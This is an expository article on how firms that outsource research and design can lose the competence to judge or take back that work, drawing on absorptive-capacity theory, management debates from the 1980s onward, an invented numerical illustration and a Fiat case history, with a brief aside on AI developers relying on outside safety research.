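# Hollowing out: how firms that outsource research lose technical competence, and whether AI developers face the same loss

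## What hollowing out means and where the idea came from

Hollowing out is the gradual loss of a firm's own technical competence after it has outsourced the work that sustained it. Outsourcing means paying another firm for work that the buyer used to do, or could have done, itself. Nearly every firm buys some of what it needs, so outsourcing can hardly be harmful in itself. But since the 1980s, writers on management and industrial policy have worried about firms that buy technical work for so long that they can no longer tell whether it is any good, and could not resume it if the supplier failed.

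A hypothetical company illustrates how this might happen. It makes refrigerated cabinets for supermarkets and builds its own compressors, the pumps that drive the cooling. A supplier offers to build the compressors from the company's drawings for less money. The company accepts and closes its production line. Its engineers still design every compressor, so they know roughly what the supplier should charge and where it might cut corners. A few years later, the supplier offers to design the next model as well. The company accepts, moves most of its compressor engineers to other work and keeps two to run a test bench. When those two retire, the company closes the bench and hires an outside laboratory to do the testing.

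Then two suppliers bid for the next generation of compressors. One promises a 15% cut in electricity use at a higher price, while the other promises little. Nobody at the company can say whether 15% is plausible, which test would settle it, or whether the new compressor would shake the cabinet's pipes loose. The laboratory could run a test, but someone has to tell it what to test for. The company takes the cheaper bid because the price is the only part of either bid its staff can assess.

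### Doing, judging and taking back

The company has lost the ability to do the work, to judge it and to bring it back in-house, and it lost these abilities at different times. It gave up production with the first contract and design with the second. After both contracts it could still judge the work, because two engineers with a test bench could catch a bad compressor or an inflated claim. It lost that ability when they retired, and may not have noticed at the time.

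It is harder to say when the company lost the ability to take the work back (reabsorption). In the first year it could have restarted production fairly easily, since it had the drawings and people who remembered the line. Ten years later it would have had to recruit a design team with nobody on staff competent to interview the candidates. A company can also have the ability to judge the work without the ability to take it back, or the reverse. While the two engineers were still at their bench, the company could judge a bid well, but it might already have been unable to afford a new factory. A richer company that could no longer judge the work could still take it back by buying the supplier, though it would have no good way of knowing whether the supplier was competent.

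The purpose of outsourcing is to stop doing the work in-house, so a firm that no longer makes its own compressors has not hollowed out for that reason alone. The important questions are whether it also loses the ability to judge that work and the option of resuming it, and whether anyone notices in time.

### From the hollow corporation to the virtual corporation

The phrase "hollow corporation" entered public debate through a special report in the American magazine *Business Week*, dated 3 March 1986. In the Economics Observatory's *The hollow corporation*, the economist John Kay tentatively credits the idea to Norman Jonas, a writer at the magazine. The idea spread quickly, and an index to the Congressional Record, govinfo's *BUSINESS WEEK (magazine)*, lists the hollow-corporation articles under both 4 March and 26 March of that year.

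The Japanese scholar Fujiwara (藤原, 1999) set out the magazine's argument in detail in *hollow corporationの多面性* ("The many sides of the hollow corporation"). A hollow corporation was a manufacturer that made little or nothing itself. It profited from design, distribution and other functions related to the product, while other firms did the manufacturing. In 1985 General Electric imported $1.4 billion worth of consumer electronics from Asia to sell in the United States under its own name. Kodak entered the video market with camcorders from Matsushita, and RCA sold Hitachi's products under its own brand and won a fifth of the market.

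*Business Week* was mainly worried about the national economy. It warned that decisions that made sense for each company could together be disastrous for American growth and living standards. Its forecast of a much poorer economy by the mid-1990s was not especially accurate. Looking back in 1999, Fujiwara found some of the predicted misery, but also manufacturers that had recovered and a service economy that had merged with information technology and had high productivity and incomes.

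The same articles also made a narrower claim about what happens inside a firm, which can't be tested by how the American economy fared. An IBM senior vice-president warned that companies that kept making short-term adjustments of this kind would understand less and less about how to use new technology, and would eventually lose the ability to design. IBM itself had brought out its personal computer quickly by buying many of the parts, and the strategy worked remarkably well in the short run. It then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on automated factories to make the important parts itself because, a second IBM executive said, a company without its own technology could not keep winning for long.

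Experts quoted in the report disagreed about how serious the loss was. Some held that a company that could not manufacture would eventually be unable to design innovative products, while others saw the loss as only a disadvantage. Much of the disagreement was over what *Business Week* called the network company, a small central organisation that contracts out nearly everything. The magazine's main example was Lewis Galoob Toys, which sold $58 million worth of toys in a year with 115 employees. Independent inventors and entertainment companies supplied most of the ideas, outside specialists did most of the design and engineering, and about a dozen contractors in Hong Kong handled manufacturing and packing, passing the labour-intensive work on to factories in China.

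The magazine's cautionary examples were suppliers that became competitors. American sports-goods companies had ordered their rackets from the Taiwanese firm Kunnan, which then entered the American market itself. Tektronix bought 20-inch colour displays from Seiko, which later sold its own model for 20% less. Losing customers to a supplier is slightly different from hollowing out, though the two are often confused, because it can happen while the firm's own engineers remain excellent. A firm can also lose its engineers to a supplier that never competes with it.

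Six years later, Bettis, Bradley and Hamel (1992) gave the argument its most durable form in *Outsourcing and industrial decline*. They blamed the "improper use" of outsourcing for part of the continuing competitive decline of many Western firms. Managers, they wrote, tended to treat outsourcing as a defensive, operational measure and to adopt it a piece at a time. Each decision might make economic sense alone, but together they might amount to "the surrender of the business's capability to compete". This loss is much harder for a firm to dismiss than the national one *Business Week* had focused on, because it falls on the firm itself and results from its own choices over time.

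Some invented figures show how the sum can go wrong when no single step does. Suppose the cabinet company's design department costs $4 million a year and serves four product lines, so that the accountants charge each line $1 million. A supplier offers to do the design for one line for $900,000, and the manager of that line accepts. The department still costs $4 million in the short run, which now falls on three lines at $1.33 million each, and the supplier's price looks better than ever to the managers who remain. After two more such decisions the last line is carrying the full $4 million, and the company closes the department. It now pays suppliers $3.6 million a year and has saved $400,000. Was the ability to judge those suppliers worth more than $400,000 a year? None of the four managers had any reason to ask. (A department that shrank in step with its work would keep the charge at $1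 million, but the supplier would still be cheaper every time, and the company would end up in the same place.)

The example depends on an omission in the accounts, which charge the department's cost to the product lines but record nothing for its usefulness in supervising suppliers. If a company does count that value, or if the supplier is so much better that the saving is large, the same series of decisions may be right. Bettis and colleagues claimed only that the harm may happen, and they limited the claim to improper outsourcing.

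By then much of the management literature was coming to favour hollow corporations. In *The Services Revolution*, Tom Peters, a popular American writer on management, described two articles in the Winter 1990 *Sloan Management Review* that he thought extraordinary, with headings that included "learning to love the hollow corporation". The argument was that a firm that gives up its factory gives up the less valuable part of its business. As factories automate, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology in Services*, which cites the *Business Week* report, most of the value added to a product comes from somewhere other than converting raw materials. The consultant Stan Davis had predicted in 1987 that value would come increasingly from intangibles, as Peters recalled in *Harmonic Convergence*.

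William Davidow and Michael Malone helped popularise a more flattering name with their book *The Virtual Corporation* (1992). *Business Week* itself put virtual corporations on its cover in February 1993, the same week that *Fortune* promoted "the modular corporation". Peters, in *"How to" Comes to Networking*, took the coincidence as a sign that the network idea was going mainstream. The online guide *The Virtual Organization* quotes *Business Week*'s definition of a virtual corporation as "a temporary network of independent companies", linked by information technology so that they can share skills, costs and access to markets. Later writers on innovation used "virtual firm" to mean the company at the centre of such a network, which coordinates the partners and suppliers that do most of its development and production.

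In seven years, *Business Week* had gone from warning about firms of this kind to celebrating them, though the structure it described had changed little. The definition did not cover what happens to the skills when a temporary network breaks up. Each partner keeps what it learned from its own share of the work, and the firm at the centre may have learned mainly how to coordinate. Henry Chesbrough and David Teece soon asked which innovations a virtual firm can manage.

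### What moves outside, and where it goes

Outsourcing concerns who does the work, and offshoring concerns the country in which they do it. A manufacturer that builds its own plant abroad offshores without outsourcing. When Galoob bought a toy idea from an American inventor, it outsourced without offshoring. General Electric did both when it bought electronics from Asia. *Business Week* treated them more or less as one phenomenon, which was reasonable for a magazine concerned with American jobs. The Japanese debate on hollowing out had a similar focus on the home country, where Fujiwara had defined it, at the level of the firm, as a weakening of the parent company's manufacturing. Ownership matters more directly than location for a firm's competence. Engineers in a company's own foreign factory are still its engineers, and it can consult them or bring them home, although distance may well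 make both harder.

The other distinction is between outsourcing production and outsourcing research or design. A firm that outsources production usually keeps the people who wrote the specification, who can check what comes back, but a firm that outsources research loses the people who would have done the checking. Kay's Economics Observatory article, a sympathetic account of hollow firms today, draws its examples mostly from production and the ownership of assets. When Apple's market value was about $2.75 trillion, it owned only about $45 billion of property, plant and inventories. Foxconn assembles its products, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the processors that Apple designs. Apple is hollow in the 1986 sense, but nothing in the example suggests that it has trouble evaluating the chips it buys.

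Firms have nonetheless outsourced more than production. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?* describes companies such as IBM outsourcing design as well as manufacturing in the 1990s, and companies such as Boeing later outsourcing innovation. *Business Week* thought this was beginning in 1986. It reported that American firms had exported blue-collar jobs in the 1960s and early 1970s and were now moving basic technology and design skills abroad too.

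### Three kinds of knowledge

Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise, assimilate and use knowledge from outside, and a firm builds it largely through its own research. The cabinet company lost this ability when it lost its test bench. Engineers who still experimented with compressors would have known how other makers had cut electricity use, and so what a supplier would need to change to reach 15%. A formal account of the idea gives the conditions under which a firm will invest in research partly to learn from others, but the IBM executive's warning already contains the main point.

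Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and that documents do not fully convey. For example, a technician may be able to hear that a bearing is about to fail but be unable to describe the sound in writing. The MIT economist Lester Thurow relied on a similar idea when he told *Business Week*, in Fujiwara's summary, that the largest technical advances come from what firms learn through continuous production, rather than from university laboratories working in isolation. This is a sweeping assertion, but if it is even partly right, a firm that outsources production and keeps design will gradually leave its designers with less to learn from.

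Integrative knowledge is knowledge of how the parts of a product affect one another and the whole. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes a car maker, given the pseudonym Alpha, that by the mid-1990s had begun to outsource the design of complete systems such as dashboards, seats and safety systems. Its managers hoped to shorten lead times, lower development costs and improve quality. As Alpha's own engineering teams shrank and fell behind on the technical detail, the company had trouble integrating the systems and deciding which trade-offs to make. A modular design, in which each system meets its neighbours at a fixed interface, can ensure that the parts fit together physically but not that they perform well together. According to the article, successful product development depends partly on knowledge of the individual components, which is a problem for any firm that hopes to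 keep control of the overall design without that knowledge.

*Strategic Outsourcing*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, represents popular advice from the same period, which was to keep core competencies and outsource the rest. The advice owes much to an article on core competence by Hamel and C. K. Prahalad, and Hamel also wrote the warning about outsourcing and decline with two coauthors. The two positions are compatible as long as a firm knows which of its competencies are core, but Alpha presumably did not count detailed knowledge of seats and dashboards among its own.

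### The evidence, and why AI developers raise the question

The evidence on how often firms lose their judgement in this way is uneven. Theory explains how outsourcing could cause the loss, and under what conditions it should do no damage. Case histories follow single organisations closely enough to suggest why they lost or kept the ability to judge outside work, but people do not choose at random which cases to write up. Statistical studies cover many more firms but measure competence indirectly.

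The same question arises for AI developers because they can research the safety of their models themselves or obtain that research from academics, contractors and outside assessors. A developer that shrinks or breaks up its own research group while relying more on outsiders could end up like the cabinet company, with a report that nobody on its staff can judge. The comparison is inexact because a developer has a good reason to want some of its safety work done by outsiders, who are freer to give it bad news, and the cabinet company had no such reason for buying compressors. But independent advice is of limited use to a developer that cannot tell whether it is sound.

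## Theories of how outsourcing erodes competence, and when it need not

The cabinet company lost the ability to judge a compressor as a side effect of decisions about other things, such as the price of a design contract or whether to replace someone who had retired. Scholars of management and innovation have described at least four ways this can happen. They often occur together, but a firm can suffer from just one, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

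### How the competence goes

People lose skills that they do not practise. An engineer who designs compressors every week knows how far a prototype's readings can drift before something is wrong. After three years of reading suppliers' reports, she still knows the theory but is less able to tell when a reading is abnormal. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, explained this kind of loss with the psychology of learning. People take in new information by linking it to what they already know, and building those links takes many trials on related problems. Learners who stop practising before they have mastered one type of problem carry little over to the next. Firms mostly get this practice as a by-product of research and manufacturing, so a firm that stops doing that work also loses the practice.

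Experts also leave, and the firm does not replace them. An engineer with few designs left to do has a good reason to move elsewhere, perhaps to the supplier, and her employer has little reason to recruit someone whose work it now buys. Hiring later may not fully restore the lost expertise. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm can buy expertise only to a limited extent, because much of what its technical staff know is specific to that firm, such as its routines, its unusual requirements, and who can help with which problem. A new compressor expert may know more thermodynamics than her predecessor but not know why the company stopped using a certain bracket. Cohen and Levinthal cited research by Lee and Allen, who found that new technical staff took considerable time to integrate, especially in product and process development.

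Keeping a few experts may not be enough to preserve a firm's competence. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. The two engineers at the test bench had this role, but a gatekeeper's colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation. If nobody else at the cabinet company could follow a test report, the company had lost part of its absorptive capacity before either engineer retired.

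Once the supplier designs the compressors, its engineers are the ones who learn from each failed prototype. The buyer sees only the final drawing and perhaps a summary of the tests. The supplier probably has other customers and learns from their failures too. Even if the buyer's engineers forget nothing, they may fall behind, because they know an earlier generation of the product. This hardly matters if compressors change slowly, but it could matter a great deal if they change every two years. A contract can require the supplier to share its reports but not its engineers' tacit knowledge, and the supplier doesn't want to teach a customer to manage without its help.

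Finally, the buyer can lose the knowledge of how parts work together, which it needs to write a specification. A specification for a compressor sets limits on power, size, noise and vibration. The acceptable vibration depends on the cabinet's pipes, and the people who knew the limit had worked on both the compressor and the cabinet. Without them, the company copies the old specification, and the new cabinet rattles even though each supplier meets the specification. Alpha, the car maker that outsourced whole systems such as seats and dashboards, had a similar difficulty. Cohen and Levinthal's account of how firms build overlapping knowledge suggests why. They cite Clark and Fujimoto, who found that product development went faster when different functions were in direct contact and solved problems together, and they describe Japanese companies that moved research staff into marketing or manufacturing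 for several years. Cohen and Levinthal expected more trouble where one unit simply hands a finished design to another, which is roughly what an outsourcing contract arranges.

A firm could give its engineers small projects to keep them in practice, but they would not learn what the supplier had learned. It could also hire replacements early, but they would still need years to learn how the parts of the product interact. These precautions add costs that do not appear in the supplier's quote.

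### Why the loss may not correct itself

Cohen and Levinthal gave two reasons why a firm that is losing its judgement may not notice and start investing again. First, a firm that has stopped working in a field does not recognise the early signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to return. Second, new knowledge builds on old, so returning costs more the longer the firm has been away. In a fast-moving field, the two can combine into what Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout", in which the firm never again uses new knowledge in that field, however valuable it is.

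They regarded this as an extreme case and did not assume that anyone had been foolish, since staying out may be cheaper once a firm has fallen far enough behind. They found it ironic that a firm needs some absorptive capacity to appreciate its value.

The same loss affects what a firm expects of itself. A company with strong engineers tends to compare its products with what the technology now allows, while one without them is more likely to look at profit and market share, and to search for something better only when those fall. The cabinet company might be content with its compressors for years, as long as supermarkets kept buying the cabinets.

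A growing supply of outside knowledge does not necessarily help either. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, applied the argument to countries and concluded that, where absorptive capacity is low enough, more knowledge elsewhere may not increase the private incentive to build that capacity. Countries that cannot already learn from others fall further behind those that can. A country can respond with public spending on education and research, but a firm has to use its own money, and its remaining staff may be unable to assess the benefit.

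### Cohen and Levinthal's model

Economists had traditionally thought of research as producing one thing, new information. Because information leaks, rivals can use it without paying for it, which discourages everybody from doing research. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, added a second product. A firm that does research also becomes better at using what other people discover. In slightly simplified notation, their equation for a single firm is:

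z = M + γ(M, δ) × (θX + T)

- z is the technical knowledge that the firm gains in a given period.
- M is the firm's own research.
- X is the combined research of its rivals.
- θ (theta) is the share of rivals' research that leaks out, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as the work of universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use. It also lies between 0 and 1, and it rises with M.
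- δ (delta) is the difficulty of learning from outside. As δ rises, γ falls.

γ multiplies everything in the second bracket, so if γ is zero, the firm gains nothing from outside, however much its rivals and the universities discover. In the model, firms also have a reason to do more research when others do more, since there is then more to absorb. When outside knowledge is so easy that anyone could use it, a firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity.

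Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, objected to two features of Cohen and Levinthal's equation. First, the share of outside knowledge that a firm absorbs, γ, does not depend on how much there is to absorb, so a firm with three engineers takes in the same fraction of ten discoveries as of ten thousand. Second, Cohen and Levinthal assumed that a firm's own research always makes more difference to γ as learning gets harder. Leahy and Neary pointed out that this cannot always be true, because extra research would not help if outside knowledge were impossible to absorb. In their more general model, research has added value as a way of learning only when absorption is neither effortless nor impossible.

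Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on 1,719 business units belonging to 318 American firms, using research spending from 1975 to 1977 and a survey of laboratory managers. They could not observe learning directly, so they tested a prediction about research spending. They reasoned that basic science is harder to apply than applied science because it is less closely targeted at a firm's needs, so firms should do more of their own research where basic science matters. The data largely supported this. Firms spent more on research relative to sales where basic science was more relevant, but not where applied science was. They also did more in-house research where knowledge came from universities than where it came from equipment suppliers. Firms apparently spent as if they needed to do research in order to learn. This is far from showing that a firm that cuts its research will lose its judgement,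 because the study compared industries at one time and did not follow firms that had cut theirs.

Later results are mixed on which firms need in-house research. Audretsch et al., in *The role of firm capabilities and industry in the knowledge spillover*, found that firms could benefit from nearby firms in their own industry with minimal research, but needed substantial internal capabilities to benefit from other industries. *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022), a study of a catching-up economy, reports almost the reverse for established firms. Those that did no research gained from knowledge both inside and outside their industry, while those that did research seemed to gain only from knowledge inside it. Perhaps a firm far behind the leaders can learn a lot from ordinary contact with its neighbours. These results show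 that γ does not always fall to zero when a firm closes its laboratory.

The model is also hard to apply to outsourcing because it concerns knowledge that leaks out or lies in the public domain, whereas the cabinet company pays for work done to order. Cohen and Levinthal named contract laboratories and suppliers as sources of relatively targeted knowledge, for which a firm needs less research of its own. By their reasoning, bought research should be among the easier kinds to absorb.

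I think judging a technology takes more expertise than using it. Any competent fitter can install a compressor, but it takes an expert to say whether it will cut electricity use by 15%.

The seller also knows more about the compressor than the buyer does. Cohen and Levinthal note that markets for information often fail because the buyer cannot value what is on offer and a self-interested seller takes advantage. Their equation leaves this problem out because it does not include a seller.

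### An illustration with numbers

The following illustration adapts the model to a firm that buys research, with invented figures. A company has 100 to spend each year. It spends M on its own research and the remaining 100 − M on outside research, which yields twice as much per unit of money because specialists do it. The company can use only a share, g, of what it buys:

output = M + g × 2 × (100 − M), where g = K/(K + 20)

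K is the company's accumulated competence. If the company keeps M steady for long enough, K settles at the same figure as M. The number 20 represents the difficulty of the outside work, and a company whose K is 20 can use exactly half of what it buys. (Martin used a curve of the same shape for absorptive capacity in 2002, according to Leahy and Neary.) In the long run, the possibilities look like this:

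| Own research (M) | Spent outside | Share the company can use (g) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 83% | 100 |
| 75 | 25 | 79% | 114 |
| 49 | 51 | 71% | 121 |
| 20 | 80 | 50% | 100 |
| 10 | 90 | 33% | 70 |

The company here does best when it spends about half its budget on outside work. If it spends less than 20 in-house, it would do better to buy nothing outside. When it spends only 10 in-house, it buys outside work worth 180 but can use only 60 of it.

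The table leaves out time. Suppose the company has spent 50 on its own research for many years, with an output of 121, and a new manager cuts that spending to 10. In the first year the same experienced people are still there to assess the research that comes in, so K is still 50 and output rises to 139. If K then closes a fifth of its gap to M each year, output is about 132 in the second year, 125 in the third and 119 in the fourth. Output doesn't fall below its level before the cut until the fourth year, so a manager who left after three years would have an excellent record. By the eighth year output is down to 96, lower than if the company had never outsourced anything, and it continues to fall towards 70.

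An attentive company might notice that output had been falling since the second year. But output would still be above its old level, and the company could explain the decline in other ways, such as a supplier having a bad year.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the outside work is easy to understand, so that the 20 becomes 5, a company that keeps only 10 for its own research has a long-run output of 130 and little reason to regret outsourcing. If the 20 becomes 100, outsourcing never pays. The loss is delayed because K declines slowly. If K closed half the gap each year, the loss would appear in the second year, and if the whole team left at once, it would appear immediately.

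The assumption least favourable to outsourcing is that only the company's own research maintains K. In practice people learn something from supervising suppliers, so a company that supervised them well would lose less. But the illustration also makes recovery easier by assuming that K rises as quickly as it falls. Even so, if a company restored its own research to 50 in the eighth year, its K would reach only about 115 by the twelfth. With lockout, the company would probably take longer to recover or never try.

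### Autonomous and systemic innovation

Outside work is much harder to use for some kinds of innovation than for others. In *When Is Virtual Virtuous?*, published in *Harvard Business Review* when virtual firms were fashionable, Chesbrough and Teece (1996) offered managers a way to tell these kinds apart. They traced the fashion to a belief that bureaucracy is bad and flexibility is good. They accepted that outsourcing sometimes helps innovation, but criticized companies that adopted it without considering where their own innovations came from.

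A firm can develop an autonomous innovation without redesigning the rest of the product. If someone invents a brighter lamp that fits the old socket, the cabinet company can try lamps from three suppliers and buy the best. A systemic innovation brings a benefit only if related parts change with it. Suppose a new refrigerant saves a lot of electricity but works at a much higher pressure. The cabinet would then need a new compressor, stronger pipes, a different heat exchanger and new controls, none of which is any use without the others.

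If four suppliers make those parts, the compressor maker may not want to retool until the pipes are settled, and the pipe maker may be waiting for the compressor. The supplier of the existing heat exchanger would rather keep selling it. Chesbrough and Teece argued that loose partnerships produce more conflicts of interest than centrally managed companies, and that partners who are comfortable with the status quo will resist an innovation that disturbs it. An integrated company, which does the related work itself, can tell all four departments to start and compensate whichever one loses out. A virtual firm has to negotiate with its suppliers, and it needs someone who can tell a real technical obstacle from an excuse.

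They also distinguish codified from tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge passes between companies fairly easily because it can be written down in a drawing, a formula or an industry standard. Tacit knowledge stays with the people who have the experience, and a partner that employs them can choose how much to share. Autonomous innovation based on codified knowledge therefore suits a virtual firm, while systemic innovation based on tacit knowledge calls for an integrated one. Mixed cases are harder to place. A firm may safely buy a lamp that depends on tacit know-how in the supplier's factory, because it needs only the lamp. Separate firms may be able to make a systemic change through a published standard, provided that one of them has enough influence to set it.

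Kippenberger (1997), in *When is virtual virtuous?*, summarised the argument as favouring large companies, because only they have the scale and scope to coordinate complementary innovations. The examples were Intel and Microsoft, which had invested heavily in their own capabilities. The point about size seems the weakest part of the argument, because systemic innovation requires authority over the related parts, and a small firm that makes the whole of a simple product also has that authority.

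The IBM personal computer shows both the appeal and the danger of a virtual approach. IBM bought the microprocessor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which got the machine to market quickly and helped make it the standard. But other manufacturers could buy the same components from Intel and Microsoft, and soon sold compatible computers. Chesbrough and Teece attribute both IBM's early success and its later loss of control to this approach. IBM had left the parts that would determine the computer's future to two companies with no particular reason to protect it.

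IBM's case is weaker evidence of hollowing out than it may appear, because the company still had many capable engineers when it lost control of the product and much of the profit.

Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson give a rival explanation of what went wrong in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, a study of new businesses at IBM and Microsoft. Each new business was very successful at first as a free-standing unit. As it grew, it had to share important assets with the company's older business, and the two came into conflict. In both companies the older business eventually gained control, which they concluded effectively crippled the new one. Microsoft was the model of investment in one's own capabilities and still had this trouble, so outsourcing can hardly be the whole explanation for IBM's. The two explanations are compatible, but the case cannot show how much of the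 damage the virtual approach did.

### The case for outsourcing innovation

The management scholar J. B. Quinn thought that keeping innovation in-house was the greater danger. In *Outsourcing Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2000), he argued that no company could out-innovate all its competitors, suppliers and outside sources of knowledge combined. A specialist supplier can spread the cost of research over many customers and learn from all of them. It can also attract people who would not want to work in a minor department of a customer's company.

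Quinn's most direct answer to the fear of hollowing out was the example of Ford. When Ford developed the Taurus in the 1980s, it went from doing 70% of the work itself to outsourcing 70% of it. It worried about losing its detailed knowledge of the car's subsystems and its ability to innovate. According to Quinn, it found that suppliers often knew more, innovated faster and better, and spared Ford much of the investment and risk. He added that, across the car industry, companies that outsourced more tended to be more innovative and to have higher margins.

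Quinn took almost the opposite view of supervision from the critics. He wrote that buyers should specify the result they want, but too often specified how the supplier should work. Because the supplier knows more about its field, he thought trying to manage it rigorously was "futile". He wanted buyers to set ambitious performance targets, keep several suppliers competing for as long as possible, and test their designs repeatedly in shared software. He also recommended employing "process masters", as Chevron did, who are specialists who travel widely and keep track of the best work inside and outside the company.

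This case would be strong if, in the numerical illustration, outside research yielded ten times as much as the company's own instead of twice as much. A company that kept only 10 for its own research would then have a long-run output of 310, and it would be absurd to prefer the 100 it could produce alone. But the same company would produce about 450 if it kept 32 for its own research. Excellent suppliers make a buyer with few researchers look successful, but they also increase how much it loses by being unable to use more of their work.

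In Quinn's own examples of good practice, firms kept the abilities that the critics say a firm must not lose. MCI, the telephone company, had about twenty times as many technical professionals working at its vendors' and partners' premises as in its own offices, but it designed the overall system, wrote all the specifications and did the system testing itself. Dell bought nearly all its component designs but kept component integration as a core competence. Quinn also wanted performance targets to be demanding but feasible, and setting such targets requires someone who knows what is feasible.

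He did recognise that outsiders can mislead a buyer, noting that government contract officers sometimes became "captured" by research groups with exciting ideas. He thought software tests with independent observers would help, and they probably do for properties that someone has thought to test.

The evidence for Quinn's case is thin in places. He claimed that leading companies had cut the cost and risk of innovation by 60% to 90%, based on interviews with practitioners he cited as examples. Profitable car makers may outsource more because good suppliers want to work with them, so the correlation does not show which came first. Ford's satisfaction with its suppliers is also ambiguous, because a buyer that had lost its judgement might be equally satisfied. Two of the outside experts Quinn praised were Enron, for its sophisticated knowledge of energy and finance, and Arthur Andersen, for its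 likely innovations in auditing. Enron went bankrupt the following year and Andersen, which had audited its accounts, collapsed soon afterwards, so their clients had good reason to want the ability to judge such experts themselves.

### The national figures

In *The Myth of the Hollowed-Out Corporation* (1990), Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, challenged the premise that American firms were hollowing out. His earlier *Filling in the Hollowed-Out Corporation* (1989) reviewed the state of American manufacturing in light of falling production costs, better products and a surge in research and development.

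The surge in research is the hardest fact for the critics to explain. Anyone who believed *Business Week*'s 1986 warning should have expected a decline. If firms build absorptive capacity by doing research, a country whose firms are doing more of it should be gaining competence. Outsourcing might even have contributed to the surge, since a manufacturer that stops making ordinary parts has more money to spend on designing the important ones.

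National figures, however, do not show which firms are doing the research. If the cabinet company dismisses twenty engineers and its supplier hires thirty, the country has more compressor research than before and the cabinet company has none. Costs may fall and quality may rise, for the reasons Quinn gave. That would reassure someone worried about American industry, but finding out whether the cabinet company could still choose between two bids would require figures on whether research rose or fell within the firms that had outsourced it, in the same technical fields.

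### Whether modular products make it safe

The most general argument that a firm can safely lose technical competence relies on modular product design. As long as each part of a product fits fixed interfaces, such as a standard plug or a software protocol, its maker can change what is inside without telling anyone. The buyer does not need to understand the inside, because it can compare competing parts by plugging them in and replace a supplier that disappoints.

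On this view, much of what looks like hollowing out is ordinary specialisation. A good interface lets firms make many innovations independently that might otherwise require coordinated changes across the system, and it replaces a good deal of tacit knowledge with written rules. Quinn described how Boeing built two prototypes of a fighter aircraft with 58 workers in its own factory, because hundreds of suppliers had developed modules that snapped together. Nintendo let outside designers create most of its games while it concentrated on the technology and marketing that supported them. It did not need to know how to write every game it sold, and a designer could fail without damaging the console.

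Modularity deserves much of this credit, but whoever defines the interfaces must understand the parts on both sides of them. Fixed interfaces also do not ensure that parts that fit together will perform well together, as the carmaker Fiat's experience with modular design suggests.

Interfaces also become obsolete. In the illustration, a stable modular design might reduce the difficulty of outside work from 20 to 5. A company that spent 10 on its own research would then produce 130, nearly as much as the 141 produced by a company that spent 50. If a new technology made the old interfaces useless and the difficulty returned to 20, the first company's output would fall to 70 and the second's to 121, even though nobody had left and no supplier had become worse.

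A defender of modularity can reply that interfaces may last for decades, and that a firm should not pay engineers indefinitely in case an interface changes. This is reasonable where interfaces rarely change, or where the firm would have time to rebuild its expertise. Firms that "know more than they make", as later scholars put it, pay to keep that expertise as insurance, and whether it is worth the expense depends on how often they need it.

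### What would settle the disagreement

Both sides expect outsourcing to save money at first, so comparing a firm's costs before the contract and a year after it would not show which side is right. If the critics are right, some of the savings should disappear as experienced staff leave, and faster where knowledge is tacit and the technology changes quickly. If Quinn is right, the savings should last because suppliers keep learning. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same firms for perhaps ten years, recording who stayed as well as what the firms spent. Estimated inverted-U curves, in which some outsourcing helps and too much hurts, fit the critics' theory, but comparing different firms could produce the same curve if struggling firms outsource more.

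A change that makes the old interfaces useless would be an especially good test of the modularity argument. Its supporters and critics both expect a thinly staffed buyer to do about as well as its rivals before the change. They disagree about the few years after it, when the buyer has to specify something it has never bought before. If the buyer can recruit the right people and recover quickly, it was probably right not to keep them on the payroll.

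A company can also test its engineers' judgement more directly. Before a supplier's prototype is tested, the engineers could write down what they expect it to do. They could also review designs with deliberately planted faults and count how many they find. If their predictions got worse and they missed more faults over the years, the company would know it was losing its judgement while it still employed people who could do something about it.

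## Case histories of organisations that could no longer judge outside work

Few organisations test their engineers' judgement in this way, so they usually discover they have lost it when a product is late, a budget is overspent or an accident happens. This happened, to differing degrees, to an Italian car maker, an American aircraft manufacturer, the company that owned Britain's railway tracks and the British submarine programme. All four also had problems that would have caused trouble even with excellent engineers.

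### Fiat

Alpha, the car maker that had trouble integrating outsourced seats and dashboards, was almost certainly Fiat. Markus Becker and Francesco Zirpoli, who wrote the MIT Sloan Management Review article about Alpha, also studied Fiat by name, and the dates and outsourced parts match. *The limits of design and engineering outsourcing* (Zirpoli, 2011) describes an unnamed European manufacturer, probably also Fiat, that took design outsourcing to an extreme. *How to avoid innovation competence loss in R&D outsourcing* (Zirpoli and Becker, 2017) draws on 79 interviews at Fiat, its two research centres and 16 of its main suppliers. These accounts should therefore count as one unusually well-documented case.

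In the late 1980s Fiat bought from more than 3,000 suppliers, which mostly made components and did little of the design. In the early 1990s it began to give them design and engineering work too, partly to save time and money and partly because cars were using more electronics, which car makers had little experience of designing. By the end of the decade, suppliers were engineering up to 85% of the components in a new Fiat, measured by value. That figure includes suppliers that Fiat owned, such as Magneti Marelli, so the share outside its control was smaller. Fiat still designed engines, sheet metal, chassis and suspensions. For most other systems, it employed people to deal with the suppliers but nobody who could design the parts.

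Fiat expected modular design to make outsourcing safe. In 1996 it reorganised its development work around a car divided into 105 systems, each of which a supplier or an internal team could develop separately. A new unit was supposed to look after component technology for every model. Becker and Zirpoli (2003), in *Organising new product development*, found that this unit outsourced around 80% of the components. It was assembling other people's components without acquiring the knowledge behind them. It also had little say in choosing suppliers, because the purchasing department had more power over the choice, and that department's job was to push prices down while raising quality standards.

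Becker and Zirpoli concluded that Fiat appeared to be "in danger of hollowing out its knowledge-base". They gathered their evidence between 1998 and 2001, before the worst of the company's troubles, so they were not simply explaining a failure after the event. But they inferred the danger mainly from how Fiat divided up the work, using Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity, and did not measure what Fiat's engineers knew.

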